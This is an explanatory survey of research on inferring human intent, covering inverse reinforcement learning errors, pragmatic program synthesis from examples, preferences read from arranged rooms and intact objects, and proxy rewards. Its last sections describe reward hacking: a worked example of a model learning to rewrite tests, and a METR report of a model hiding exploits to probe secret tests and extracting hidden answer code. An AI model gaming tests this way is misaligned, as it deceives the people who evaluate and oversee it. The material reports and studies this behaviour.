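The models work just as badly when the robot is wrong about what actions lead to. Someone may take the long way home because she knows the bridge is closed. If the robot thinks the bridge is open, it will try to explain her choice by something she likes about the longer route.

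Skalse and Abate pointed out in 2022 that these results require an exact match, and expected a nearly correct discount factor to give a nearly correct reward. But when they measured the size of the error in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they found that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends the result about what actions lead to, so that it covers any behaviour that can be calculated from the values of actions under optimal play. These results show what can happen when the set of possible rewards is very broad. A robot choosing between two goals in a kitchen may be much safer, provided that the right goal is one of the two.

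Even with a perfect model of how the person acts, a learned reward may fail in a new environment. Skalse and Abate show that under the standard models, two rewards can produce identical behaviour in the environment the robot observed but different behaviour once actions have different effects. Changing only the starting position does not cause this problem. For example, a robot that has watched someone drive from every corner of a dry car park may learn a reward that leads to the right choices there but the wrong ones when the car park ices over.

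## Programs inferred from the examples a user chooses

People who cannot program can show a computer what they want by giving it examples. In program synthesis from examples, a user supplies a few inputs with the outputs she wants, and a synthesizer searches for a program that turns each input into its output. For example, if a user of Microsoft Excel types "G" next to "Gordon Freeman", the FlashFill feature finds a program that takes the first letter of the first word, and can then run that program on the rest of the column.

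The program also has to be right on the rows she has not filled in, where many programs that fit her examples differ. Pu and colleagues, who treated examples as utterances in 2020, describe a user who turns "Richard Feynman" into "Mr Feynman". A program that prints "Mr Feynman" for every input fits this example. One earlier system avoided such programs by penalising fixed text, but this led it to take the "r" in "Mr" from "Richard", so its program turned "Stephen Wolfram" into "Ms Wolfram".

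When several programs fit the examples, designers usually choose between them by building in a preference, such as for shorter programs or for less fixed text. The Wolfram case shows how a sensible preference can backfire. Pu and colleagues instead ask which program a user trying to be informative would have illustrated with these examples.

### A line segment in four cells

In their smallest case, the program is an unbroken line segment that occupies one or more of four cells in a row, which gives ten possible programs. Each example reveals whether one cell is occupied or empty. The user marks cell 2 as occupied and then cell 3. Four segments fit: 2–3, 1–3, 2–4 and 1–4. A literal synthesizer gives each a probability of 1/4, but most people would probably guess 2–3, because they would assume the user was marking the ends of the segment.

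The pragmatic synthesizer uses the layers of the Rational Speech Acts model, applied to one example at a time. It assumes that the user picks among the examples that are true of her program, with

P(next example | program, earlier examples) ∝ 1 / (number of programs that would still fit)

Suppose her segment is 2–3.

- **First example.** She could reveal that cell 1 is empty, cell 2 occupied, cell 3 occupied or cell 4 empty. Each leaves six possible segments, so she marks cell 2 with probability 0.25.
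- **Second example.** She does not repeat an example, so three remain. Revealing that cell 1 is empty would leave three segments, and either of the others would leave four. She marks cell 3 with probability (1/4) / (1/3 + 1/4 + 1/4), or 0.3.

The probability of both marks in this order is 0.25 × 0.3, or 0.075. The same calculation for the other segments gives the rest of the table. Dividing each product by the sum of all the products gives the probability the synthesizer assigns to each segment.

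| Segment | Marks cell 2 first | Then marks cell 3 | Product | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.075 | 0.31 |
| 1–3 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.067 | 0.28 |
| 2–4 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.051 | 0.21 |
| 1–4 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.046 | 0.19 |

The longer segments become less likely because a user who had one of them in mind could have chosen better examples. For instance, marking cells 1 and 4 would have left 1–4 as the only possibility.

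The belief in 2–3 rises modestly, from 0.25 to 0.31. It would rise to 0.40 if alpha, which measures how reliably the user picks informative examples, were 2 instead of 1. But a synthesizer that returns its best guess needs only a small lead. The pragmatic synthesizer returns 2–3 after the user reveals two cells, whereas ruling out every alternative would take all four.

### Chickens, pigs and pebbles

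Pu and colleagues tested the idea in 2020 with patterns of coloured chickens, coloured pigs and colourless pebbles on a 7-by-7 grid. Their rules could produce 17,976 different patterns, and each example revealed the symbol on one square. They recruited 55 people through Mechanical Turk and analysed results from the 48 who passed a quiz on the instructions. Each person had to get two "robots", one literal and one pragmatic, to recreate ten patterns. The robot displayed its current guess after each symbol the person placed.

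Participants needed an average of 2.8 fewer symbols with the pragmatic robot than with the literal one (95 percent interval 2.35 to 3.22), and 77 percent found the pragmatic robot easier to work with. They also improved with practice. The researchers' fitted line falls from about 6.0 symbols on the first pattern to 4.7 on the tenth with the pragmatic robot, and from 8.3 to 7.9 with the literal one. The difference between these rates of improvement was not quite significant.

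In a survey afterwards, participants said they developed different habits with the two robots. They could place symbols at opposite corners and the pragmatic robot would infer the pattern's size, much as marks on cells 2 and 3 suggest the segment 2–3. With the literal robot, they had to surround the pattern with pebbles to keep it from guessing a larger one.

The researchers also simulated a user who chose examples exactly as the model predicts. People did about as well as this simulated user when they worked with the pragmatic robot, but needed significantly more symbols than it did when they worked with the literal robot. The simulated user did about as well with either robot. Pu and colleagues suggest that people naturally expect a listener to consider why they chose their examples, and struggle when it doesn't. Another likely reason is that the simulated user can calculate how many of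 the 17,976 patterns would remain possible after each symbol, so it can tell at once when a pebble outside the pattern would be more useful than another corner. A person has to learn this from the robot's wrong guesses.

A simple built-in preference for patterns with fewer animals, and then for patterns with fewer kinds of animal, did nearly as well as the pragmatic robot. The simulated user needed 3.8 symbols on average with this preference and 3.34 with the pragmatic robot. The comparison involved no human participants and probably favoured the pragmatic robot, which had an exact model of the simulated user. The pragmatic robot's clearer advantage is that the researchers didn't have to invent a preference for it.

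### A ranking that follows from the examples

Pu, Vaduguru and colleagues (2023) proved in *Amortizing Pragmatic Program Synthesis with Rankings* that when the user gives a single example, the pragmatic synthesizer always puts the programs that fit it in the same relative order, whatever the example is. This helps explain why the two methods performed so similarly.

They illustrate their method with regular expressions, which are patterns that match some strings of characters and reject others. Suppose there are four patterns, and the user can give one of four matching strings: 0, 00, 01 or 001. For each pattern, the table shows the sum of 1 / (number of patterns that match the string) over all the strings that pattern matches.

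| Pattern | Strings it matches | Sum | Score (1 / sum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two 0s, then one or more 1s | 001 | 0.33 | 3.0 |
| A single 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| One or more 0s, then a single 1 | 01, 001 | 0.83 | 1.2 |
| One or more 0s, then any number of 1s or none | 0, 00, 01, 001 | 2.33 | 0.43 |

A user chooses a string with probability 1 / (number of patterns it fits), divided by the sum of that quantity over all the strings that fit her pattern. The numerator is the same for every pattern that matches the string, so the probabilities the synthesizer assigns to those patterns depend only on their scores. If she types 01, two patterns fit, with scores of 1.2 and 0.43. The synthesizer gives "0s, then a single 1" a probability of 0.74 and the broader pattern 0.26. A literal synthesizer would assign the same probabilities after a single example if its prior were proportional to the scores.

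With several examples, a fixed ranking may not be enough. In the four-cell game, segment 1–3 ranks above 2–4 when the user marks cell 2 first but below it when she marks cell 3 first, so no single ranking can reproduce both results.

Pragmatic reasoning does not always help the synthesizer choose between programs that fit the user's example. Suppose the only candidates are "Mr" plus the surname and "M" plus the person's lower-case initial and surname, in a column where only Richard's name begins with R. The two programs give different outputs on every other row, so a user with either one in mind could have ruled out the other equally well. The programs therefore get the same score, and after "Mr Feynman" the synthesizer gives each a probability of 0.5. The same is true of any two programs when they are the only candidates and the user can choose any input and give its output. To prefer the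 right program here, the synthesizer needs the information that "Mr" is a title.

When a user can give only strings that match the pattern she has in mind, her examples can't rule out a broader pattern. For instance, every string that matches "0s, then a single 1" also matches a broader pattern that allows 00 as well. But a user who meant the broader pattern could have typed 00, so if she didn't, that is evidence against it.

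Vaithilingam, Pu and Glassman (2023), in *The Usability of Pragmatic Communication in Regular Expression Synthesis*, tested a literal synthesizer and a pragmatic one with 30 people, most of them graduate students. The study used 350 patterns made from 0s and 1s. Each participant tried to convey four patterns to both synthesizers. Half the participants could give only strings that the pattern should match, and half could also give strings it should reject.

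| Share of patterns conveyed | Literal | Pragmatic |
|---|---|---|
| Matching strings only | 48% | 95% |
| Matching and rejected strings | 97% | 98% |

When participants could give only matching strings, they failed to convey 23 percent of the patterns to the literal synthesizer, even after giving as many strings as they were allowed. Allowing rejected strings closed the gap in success between the literal and pragmatic synthesizers, but participants still used more examples with the literal one. Across both groups, the median was five examples with the literal synthesizer and two with the pragmatic one. Participants found it hard to think of strings that a pattern should reject. When they could give both kinds, they gave the pragmatic synthesizer nearly five times as many matching strings as rejected ones, and relied more on rejected strings with the literal synthesizer.

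The literal synthesizer was a weak baseline because it picked at random among the patterns that fit the examples. Vaithilingam and colleagues could not use the common rule of preferring the shortest program, which would always have returned the pattern that matches every string of 0s and 1s. They did not test a hand-made rule for preferring some patterns over others, so the study does not show how much of the pragmatic synthesizer's advantage would remain over a synthesizer that used one.

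### Larger sets of programs

The exact method is slow because it compares every program with every example, and then with every other program. Without shortcuts, a single example in the grid experiment would take on the order of 100 billion steps. In 2020, Pu and colleagues made this manageable by storing in advance which programs fit each example. Vaithilingam and colleagues used only 350 patterns so that their synthesizer could respond while people waited.

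In *Efficient Pragmatic Program Synthesis with Informative Specifications*, Vaduguru, Ellis and Pu (2022) broke each program into parts. A grid pattern is defined by nine choices, such as where its left edge is and how thick its border is. Their synthesizer infers each choice separately and multiplies the probabilities, as if the choices were independent.

In the four-cell game, after marks on cells 2 and 3, the left end is equally likely to be at 1 or 2, and the right end at 3 or 4. Multiplying these probabilities gives each of the four possible segments a probability of 1/4, which is correct because the two ends are independent. If the user reveals only that cell 1 is empty, the ends are no longer independent, and multiplying puts 14 percent of the probability on impossible segments whose left end is to the right of their right end.

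Vaduguru and colleagues tested the shortcut in 2022 on examples for 1,000 randomly chosen programs and on the examples people had given in the grid experiment. On examples from a simulated informative user, the literal synthesizer did about equally well with and without the shortcut. On examples that people had given to the exact literal robot, it did better with the shortcut. The researchers suggest that people may think of a pattern one part at a time, such as choosing an example to show where one edge is. The pragmatic version of the shortcut did worse than the exact method on human examples. A version that used a neural network for the literal layer did worse still, probably because errors in the nine parts multiplied.

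The 2023 ranking paper offers a simpler shortcut. Pu and colleagues ran the exact pragmatic synthesizer on simulated conversations and recorded how it ranked the programs after each example. They then started from a random ranking of all the programs and kept swapping pairs that disagreed with the recorded rankings until little was left to correct. When someone uses the synthesizer, it only has to find the programs that fit the user's examples and return the highest-ranked one.

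This let them use 3,500 regular expressions, ten times as many as before. Eight people each tried to convey four of these expressions, and succeeded 94 percent of the time with the ranking and 66 percent with a literal synthesizer. The researchers also replayed the examples people had given in the two earlier studies to see how often each method would have found the right program.

| Examples replayed | Literal | Single ranking | Exact pragmatic |
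|---|---|---|---|
| Grid patterns, given to the literal robot | 64% | 72% | 75% |
| Grid patterns, given to the pragmatic robot | 15% | 50% | 92% |
| Regular expressions, given to the literal synthesizer | 28% | 82% | 88% |
| Regular expressions, given to the pragmatic synthesizer | 13% | 68% | 82% |

The ranking was about as fast as the literal method and far faster than the exact one, but it lost much of its accuracy on grid patterns when people had adapted to the exact pragmatic robot. These users had learned that a few corners were enough, and they stopped once that robot guessed correctly. If they had been using the ranking or the literal method live, they could have added more examples, so the replay probably understates how well both methods would work in practice.

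Building the ranking still requires running the exact method beforehand. Vaduguru, Fried and Pu (2023) avoided this in *Generating Pragmatic Examples to Train Neural Program Synthesizers* by training two neural networks, one that generates examples for a program and one that generates programs for a set of examples. The networks are first trained on randomly chosen examples. For each new training program, the first network generates candidate examples, and the second generates rival programs that fit the examples chosen so far. The method applies the Rational Speech Acts calculation to this small set of examples and programs, keeps the example that best distinguishes the intended program from its rivals, and repeats the process to choose the next example. The researchers retrained both networks on the results and chose the version trained for five rounds, with 1,024 programs in each round.

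They tested it in 2023 on a much richer set of regular expressions. Eleven people could give up to ten examples to convey each expression, using both strings it matched and strings it rejected.

| Synthesizer | Patterns found within ten examples |
|---|---|
| Trained on random examples | 43% |
| Also trained on 400 sets of examples written by people | 59% |
| Also trained on generated informative examples | 66% |

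The last two figures have standard errors of about 4 to 5 percentage points, so the difference between them could be due to chance. Generated examples seem to work about as well as examples from people, which cost more to collect, but the researchers did use another 40 human-written sets to choose which round of training to keep.

In one test case, a user wanted a 4 followed by at least two As, and typed a 4 followed by a long row of As. The network trained on random examples inferred "one or more As", while the one trained on informative examples correctly inferred "two or more". The researchers' explanation is that a user who wanted to accept 4A would probably have typed it.

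The gap in success remained in this experiment even though people could give rejected strings. The limit of ten examples and the larger set of patterns may explain why the result differs from that of Vaithilingam and colleagues.

### Language models as program writers

A language model trained on code can write programs in a general-purpose language such as Python, so nobody has to list the possible programs in advance. In its review of earlier work, *Programming by Examples Meets Historical Linguistics* (2025) notes that such models had been poor at inferring programs from examples alone. Further training helped as long as the new tasks resembled the training tasks.

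*Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (Chan and Cotterell, 2026) uses a language model's probabilities as the prior. The model writes a sample of candidate programs, and the synthesizer groups those that give the same outputs on a fixed set of test inputs. The synthesizer then asks the user for the right output on the test input with the highest expected information, the measure Mindermann and colleagues used to choose questions about rewards. It stops when one group of programs has more than half the probability.

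They tested the method on 1,114 Python functions, with a limit of 30 examples and a computer answering in place of a user. They compared it with a language model that chose its own questions and stopped when it was confident. The method was more accurate with five of the six models, by up to 22 percentage points. With a 32-billion-parameter model and ten starting examples, accuracy rose from 30 to 42 percent. All six models were open-weight and had 3 to 32 billion parameters, so these scores are weak evidence of what the strongest current models can do.

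The main weakness was an overconfident prior. The group of programs to which a model assigned the highest probability was the right one far less often than that probability implied, so the synthesizer often stopped too early, on a wrong program. Overestimating beta causes similar overconfidence when a robot interprets someone's actions.

Chan and Cotterell's synthesizer treats the user's starting examples only as facts the program must fit, and infers nothing from why she chose them. It chooses all later inputs itself, so the user supplies only the outputs and there is no choice of input by her to interpret.

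Cao, Apel and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Reasoning Improves LLM Code Generation*, do interpret a user's choice, but it is her choice of words. Their method, CodeRSA, starts with ten programs that a language model has written for one instruction. The user could have written countless other instructions, so the model makes up a choice set by describing what each of the ten programs does. The method then compares the programs in pairs:

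margin for A over B = [log P(A | instruction) − log P(A | description of B)] − [log P(B | instruction) − log P(B | description of A)]

Program A wins a comparison if the margin is positive. Its final score combines the number of comparisons it wins with how probable it is under the model, averaged across the instruction and all the descriptions.

CodeRSA had the best average accuracy in 10 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. In one combination, it chose a correct program 59.9 percent of the time, compared with 55.4 percent for the next best method and 49.5 percent for picking at random. But the contests alone did better than taking the program the model rated most probable in only six of the 12 combinations. Much of the gain therefore depends on combining the contests with the average.

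The pairwise contest also differs from the reasoning that leads from "some" to "not all". To reason that way, a listener would consider whether a user who wanted program A would have written a description of A instead. The contest compares her instruction only with the description of the rival program. Cao and colleagues also tried a more direct version of the Rational Speech Acts model that included all the descriptions at once, but it did worse than CodeRSA in the settings they tested. They attribute this to near-duplicates among the descriptions. If several descriptions say almost the same thing as the user's instruction, they share its probability, and a program can lose because there are many ways to describe it. They also cite negative results from a 2024 attempt to apply this kind of reasoning to spreadsheet formulas.

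### What the user had in view

Examples determine what a program does only on the inputs the user thought to include, so an example with "Richard Feynman" does not settle the output for "Stephen Wolfram". Similarly, a proxy reward determines a robot's behaviour only in its training environment, so Alice's test on grass and dirt did not settle what the robot should do on lava.

Chan and Cotterell give a bound on how often a program that passes all the tests will still be wrong. With 95 percent confidence, its error rate is at most

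(ln(1 / prior probability of the program) + ln 20) / (number of test inputs)

If a program has a prior probability of 1 in 1,000 and gives the right output on all 256 test inputs, the bound is about 4 percent. The bound applies only to new inputs drawn at random from the same source as the test inputs, so if the tests came from a list of men's names, it does not cover women's names.

A pragmatic synthesizer tries to infer more from the user's examples by also using the fact that she left others out. This is reasonable if she chose her examples to teach the program, as people did in these experiments, where the researchers showed them the target program and asked them to convey it. But someone working on her own spreadsheet may just fill in the first row, or may not know what is further down.

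Suppose she wants the broad pattern from the earlier table, one or more 0s followed by any number of 1s or none, but her screen shows only 01 and 001, and she types 01. A synthesizer that assumes she could have typed any of the four strings gives the narrower pattern, with a single 1, a probability of 0.74, because it treats her as having passed over 0 and 00. If it modeled her as choosing only between 01 and 001, it would give each pattern 0.5, since both patterns match both strings. Inverse reward design likewise accounts for the limits of the training environment, and so leaves the robot's belief about lava unchanged. The synthesizer could then ask her whether 00 should match, if its own test inputs include a string with no 1s.

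## What an arranged room or an undisturbed world reveals

People also leave evidence of what they want or know in the places where they live and work. A host who leaves the front-door key on top of an open guest book expects her guest to work out what the key is for. If a vase has stood unbroken in her hall for years, she has probably been walking round it, though she didn't put it there as a message.

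### Keys on trays

Ying, Van Uitert and colleagues (2026), in *Pragmatic Reasoning in Design*, used a grid game to study deliberate arrangements. A user wants to reach some fruit behind locked doors. Each door has its own key, but the keys all look alike. Before he arrives, a designer who knows which key opens which door puts each key on one of several trays. She cannot leave a note, so the positions of the keys are his only clue.

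In an assistance game, the robot doesn't know the human's goal. Here both players know that the user wants fruit, but the user has to infer how the room works.

The researchers compare two models of the designer and two of the user. D is the number of steps from the user's starting point to a tray and then to a door.

Literal designer: P(tray | door) ∝ exp(−beta × D)

Literal user: P(door | tray) ∝ exp(−beta × D)

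Pragmatic designer: P(tray | door) ∝ exp(beta × [a × log(literal user's belief in the right door) − b × D])

Pragmatic user: P(door | tray) ∝ pragmatic designer's P(tray | door)

The literal designer only tries to save the user steps, and the literal user guesses that a key opens whichever door is nearer. The pragmatic designer also considers what the literal user would conclude, with a and b as the weights on informing him and on saving steps. The pragmatic user starts with equal belief in each door and applies Bayes' rule to her choice. (The paper's own formula uses a measure of the user's error that, as printed, is infinite unless he is already certain. Reversing its direction gives the logarithm above, which is also how the Rational Speech Acts model measures informativeness.)

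Suppose a room has two doors and two trays, one on the left and one in the centre. Beta and both weights are 1.

| | Left tray | Centre tray |
|---|---|---|
| Steps to fetch the key and reach door 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Steps to fetch the key and reach door 2 | 7 | 5 |
| Literal user's belief that the key opens door 1 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Pragmatic designer's choice if it opens door 1 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Pragmatic designer's choice if it opens door 2 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
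| Pragmatic user's belief that the key opens door 1 | 0.95 | 0.27 |

The literal user learns nothing from a key in the centre tray, because the tray is equally far from both doors. The pragmatic user gives door 2 a probability of 0.73, since a designer whose key opened door 1 would probably have used the left tray. If the designer gave five times as much weight to informing the user, that probability would rise to 0.95. If the room had no left tray, it would stay at 0.5.

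People made the same inference in a layout of this kind, favouring door 2 when the key was in a central tray. In another layout, the key was in a tray beside the corridor that separated the doors. The literal model gave each door about 0.5, but people rated door 1 near 0.9. The pragmatic model also favoured door 1, though less strongly than people did.

Ying and colleagues recruited 60 people as designers and 50 as users. The study used ten maps, each with three different pairings of keys and doors, for a total of 30 scenarios. Each participant completed ten trials. Users saw the placement that designers had chosen most often for each scenario, and knew that another person had arranged the room to help them. Users then rated how far they agreed that a given key opened a given door.

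| Correlation with people's responses | Literal model | Pragmatic model |
|---|---|---|
| Designers' placements | 0.316 | 0.954 |
| Users' ratings | 0.906 | 0.949 |

The designers were clearly doing more than saving steps. The evidence about users is weaker, because the literal model predicts their ratings well and the 95 percent intervals for the two correlations overlap (0.857 to 0.939 and 0.922 to 0.967). Guessing the nearer door probably works most of the time when a helpful person has placed the keys. The researchers also fitted each model's parameters to people's responses, which tends to make a model look more accurate than it is, especially if it has more parameters. That could hardly explain the gap between the designer models, but it might explain some of the much smaller gap between the user models.

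The literal user is also a weak baseline because he doesn't ask why the designer chose one tray over another. In the example, a user who assumed that she only wanted to save him steps would give door 2 a probability of 0.64, because the centre tray shortens the trip to door 2 and doesn't change the trip to door 1. Some of the pragmatic user's advantage may therefore come from considering the designer's options rather than from assuming that she wants to inform him.

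The pragmatic designer model did badly in one scenario. It rated two trays as equally good, but some people chose a third, much as a literal designer would.

### Recognising a movement as a message

The users in this game knew that someone had arranged the room for them, but an observer usually has to work that out. In *People infer communicative action through an expectation for efficient communication*, Royka, Chen and colleagues (2022) studied a similar problem, how people recognize that a body movement is meant to communicate. They proposed that people see a movement this way when it quickly becomes clear that it serves no physical purpose.

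In their first study, 30 people watched videos of a dot that represented an anthropologist walking around an island. She was either doing tasks or signalling to a helicopter overhead, and participants rated how likely it was that she was signalling. The researchers scored each of the 23 paths for how unlikely it would be if she were just going somewhere:

rarity = 1 − (shortest distance from start to end / distance walked)

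Someone who walks 10 metres and ends 4 metres from where she started scores 0.6, and someone who returns to her starting point scores 1. Average ratings correlated with rarity at 0.80, and at 0.87 in a replication with 30 new people. In a second study, ratings also rose when the walker retraced her path, even though the total distance stayed the same.

The setting mattered as well as the shape of the path. When the researchers drew lakes close to both sides of a path, giving the walker a reason to go that way, the average rating of how communicative it seemed fell from 4.64 to 2.99 out of 7. Another group, who heard nothing about signalling, did not find it significantly harder to think of ordinary reasons for the rarer paths, so people weren't calling paths communicative just because they could think of no other explanation.

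Later studies used videos of a woman who stopped stirring a bowl to make a hand movement, such as wiping her hands. In some versions she made the movement away from anything it could affect, and in others she repeated it three times. Participants saw an altered version beside the ordinary one and chose which was communicative, so guessing would be correct 50 percent of the time.

| Share choosing the altered version | Displaced movement | Repeated movement |
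|---|---|---|
| US students | 84% | 91% |
| Residents of San Borja, a Bolivian town | 61% | 76% |
| Tsimane', who farm and forage in the Bolivian Amazon | 56–58% | 61–63% |

All three groups did better than chance, but Royka and colleagues warn that the groups may have understood the task differently. The researchers also asked an indirect question, whether someone else was in the room with the woman. When she made a movement that was both displaced and repeated, US participants said yes in 95 percent of trials and Tsimane' participants in 79 percent. When she made the ordinary movement, both groups mostly answered that she was alone.

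In most of these studies, participants knew that about half of the videos would show communication, or a second person in the room. That probably made them more inclined to see messages than they would be in everyday life.

These results suggest that an observer might recognise a demonstration as a lesson by its odd movements. The people showing which tiles were safe in Ho and colleagues' experiment looped back and forth between coloured tiles, and Royka and colleagues' participants took this kind of movement as a signal. A well-placed key doesn't look odd, because the designer is trying to be efficient as well as informative, so a robot that looked only for odd behaviour would miss most of what she was telling it.

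### Objects that somebody moved

People can also infer intentions from objects when nobody is there to watch. *The Social Representation of the Physical World* (Lopez-Brau, 2023) gives the examples of a stack of stones on a fading trail, a hat on a chair and a rope a few inches above a lawn. The rope is too low to stop anyone, so it only works if people infer that somebody put it there to keep them off the grass. The stones suggest a trail marker because stones rarely end up stacked by chance, but at the foot of a cliff they might just have fallen that way.

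*Traces of Our Past* (Jara-Ettinger and Schachner, 2024) reviews experiments on what people infer from physical traces. People who see an orderly arrangement tend to think a person made it, but this tendency can disappear or even reverse when gravity could have produced the same arrangement. People also learn from traces that nobody meant to leave. Even young children can look at a dresser with some drawers open and judge whether the person who opened them knew where to find what she wanted. *Social inferences from physical evidence via Bayesian event reconstruction* (Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger) proposes that people do this by mentally reconstructing what the person must have done.

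### What an unbroken vase suggests

Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, gave a robot a similar ability. Alice asks it to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase in its way. But she has been walking around this room herself, and the vase is intact. The robot can ask which true rewards would have led her to leave the room like this:

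P(current state | reward) = sum of P(past behaviour | reward) over all past behaviour that ends in the current state

This is inverse reinforcement learning when the robot sees only the final state. The robot still assumes that Alice is noisily rational, but it has to consider everything she might have done earlier.

Suppose that each time Alice crosses the room, she chooses between two equally long routes, one through the spot where the vase stands and one around it. If she doesn't care about the vase, she goes around it with probability 0.5. If breaking it would lower her reward by 2 points and beta is 1, that probability is 0.88. The robot initially thinks the two cases are equally likely. Seeing the vase intact raises its belief that she cares to 0.64 after one crossing and 0.94 after five, but leaves it at 0.5 if she has never crossed.

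The robot also needs to know how the world changes without human effort. The calculation assumes that a broken vase stays broken. If a housekeeper replaced broken vases every morning, the robot would find an intact one whatever Alice had done, and its belief would stay at 0.5. If apples dropped from the tree into the basket, finding them there wouldn't suggest that Alice wants apples. Shah and colleagues gave their robot a complete model of these changes, which it could not have learned from a single state.

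In 2019 they tested the method in small grid worlds. Their robot found the reward that best explained the state and added it to the reward it had been given. They compared this robot with three others. One followed only the given reward, one also penalised any change from the starting state, and one penalised actions that made other states harder to reach.

| | Given reward only | Penalty for change | Penalty for lost options | Reward inferred from the state |
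|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase in the way | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Moving toy train in the way | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apples to pick, no reward given | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Train needs a battery, reward mentions the train | Succeeds | Only if the penalty is small | Only if the penalty is small | Succeeds |
| Train needs a battery, reward omits the train | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
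| Vase far from Alice's route | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

The robot that penalised change immediately broke the toy train to stop it from moving. The robot that inferred the reward took into account that the train moves by itself, so it gave no weight to the train's position. In the battery test, it observed that one of two batteries was gone and the train was still running, and inferred that Alice was willing to use batteries to keep it running. Under both penalties, using a battery counted as harm.

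The far-away vase is much like the lava in inverse reward design. Alice's route from her known starting point never went near the vase, so finding it intact gives the robot no evidence about what she wants, and the robot breaks it. When the robot doesn't know where she started, it considers routes that would have taken her past the vase, and it avoids breaking the vase. The robot does better with less information here, but only because it treats the intact vase as evidence that she avoided breaking it on routes she may never have taken.

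The robot also has to know roughly how long Alice has been active. If it assumes too short a time, it learns little about what she wants. If it assumes too long a time, it still learns what to avoid, but it may miss what she wants done. If Alice picked two apples in a few steps, she probably likes apples, but if she took 100 steps, she probably hardly cares about them.

No people took part in these tests, and the researchers chose the features by hand. For each method, they also tuned how much weight to give the inferred reward or penalty relative to the given reward.

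*Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to simulated bodies with many joints by training neural networks to work backwards from an observed state to what probably came before it. From a single state, including each joint's speed, the system learned to balance a running robot called a cheetah on its front leg, although it sometimes fell over. For simpler skills, reconstructing the past did not always improve results. Given one state from a cheetah running backwards, the full method scored 5,730, while simply rewarding similarity to that state scored 12,443. *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* (2025) combined the current arrangement of a home with earlier observations of its owner putting things away, so that a tidying robot could learn where the owner wants them.

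### Reading a leftover as a message

The user who finds a key in the centre tray can reason that the designer would have put it elsewhere if it opened the other door. The robot that finds an intact vase can infer only that the vase would more likely be broken if Alice did not care about it, because she did not choose its state to inform anyone. The designer's choice set is the trays, while Alice's contains all the ways she could have moved around the room.

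Suppose Alice dropped the key in the centre tray because her hands were full, not to tell a user anything. She would have done so whichever door it opened, so the user should give each door a probability of 0.5. A pragmatic user would still give door 2 a probability of 0.73, or 0.95 if he assumed she cared a lot about informing him.

A robot that treated a house as a message could make this mistake with every object in it, taking a pile of clothes on the floor as a request to keep clothes there. Treating the pile as incidental is safer but doesn't tell the robot what the owner wants. Lindner and colleagues give the example of Bob, whose room is messy because he is too busy to clean it. The robot can see that tidying was not worth his time, but would struggle to infer how clean he would ideally want the room. If Bob shares the room, its state also depends on what the other occupants did and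 how they got in each other's way, which the method does not model.

People also depend on conditions they did nothing to create. Alice wants oxygen in the air, but her past behaviour does not explain why it is there, so Shah and colleagues' method would not infer that she wants it. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) attribute this match between people and their surroundings to evolution, and treat it as a separate reason why the present state of the world carries information about human preferences. A household robot can probably manage without knowing that Alice needs oxygen, but a system that could change the atmosphere would need to know.

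## Language models trained on imperfect rewards

The robot that found an unbroken vase had to infer from that one fact that Alice might care about it. A large language model has learned from an enormous amount of human writing and can usually say why someone would want a vase left alone. But the usual training methods simply make high-scoring outputs more likely, so they don't require the model to use this knowledge to work out what its designers meant by a reward and act on that.

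### What training on a proxy reinforces

Once a language model has learned to predict text, developers often train it further by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, a grader scores them, and the algorithm raises the probability of the responses that scored well. Wang and colleagues describe three common kinds of grader: a reward model, which learns to predict which of two responses people prefer; another language model acting as a judge; and a program that checks the answer, for example by running tests on the model's code.

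Each kind of grader captures only part of what the designers care about. A reward model reduces many people's judgements to one number and may give higher scores to an authoritative tone. An AI judge passes its own biases on to the model it grades. A checking program checks only the final answer, not the steps, so a model can get full marks for a guess with invented reasoning.

Training on human preferences usually maximises

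average proxy reward − lambda × divergence from the starting model

The second term keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour. It discourages strange responses in general, but it doesn't represent anything about what the designers intended.

An agent using inverse reward design infers the true reward and plans for it, so a better inference changes what the agent does. A model trained on the proxy gets the same score for the same output, whatever it has inferred about the true reward. Suppose a model can either attempt a coding task honestly, which passes 30 percent of the time, or rewrite the test so that any code passes. At first, it rewrites the test 1 percent of the time. If each round of training reinforces the two strategies in proportion to how often they pass, the odds of rewriting grow by a factor of 1 / 0.3, or about 3.3, per round. The model then rewrites the test 3 percent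 of the time after one round and 55 percent after four.

This simple version ignores improvement in honest attempts, which would slow the change. It also has no term for what the model believes about its designers. Even if the model fully understood that they wanted the test left alone, and this cut its initial rate of rewriting the test to one in 10,000, it would still be rewriting the test in most attempts after eight rounds. Understanding would prevent this only if it kept the model from ever trying the exploit, because training can't reinforce behavior that never occurs.

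### Cheating that the model can recognise

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June 2026. It defined cheating as raising the score by exploiting bugs in the evaluation or by using strategies the task disallowed. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than for any public model it had tested with the same basic agent setup. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

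METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate depended mostly on how METR counted the model's cheating.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
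| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not stated |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, and 270 hours is far beyond the range METR's tasks can measure reliably.

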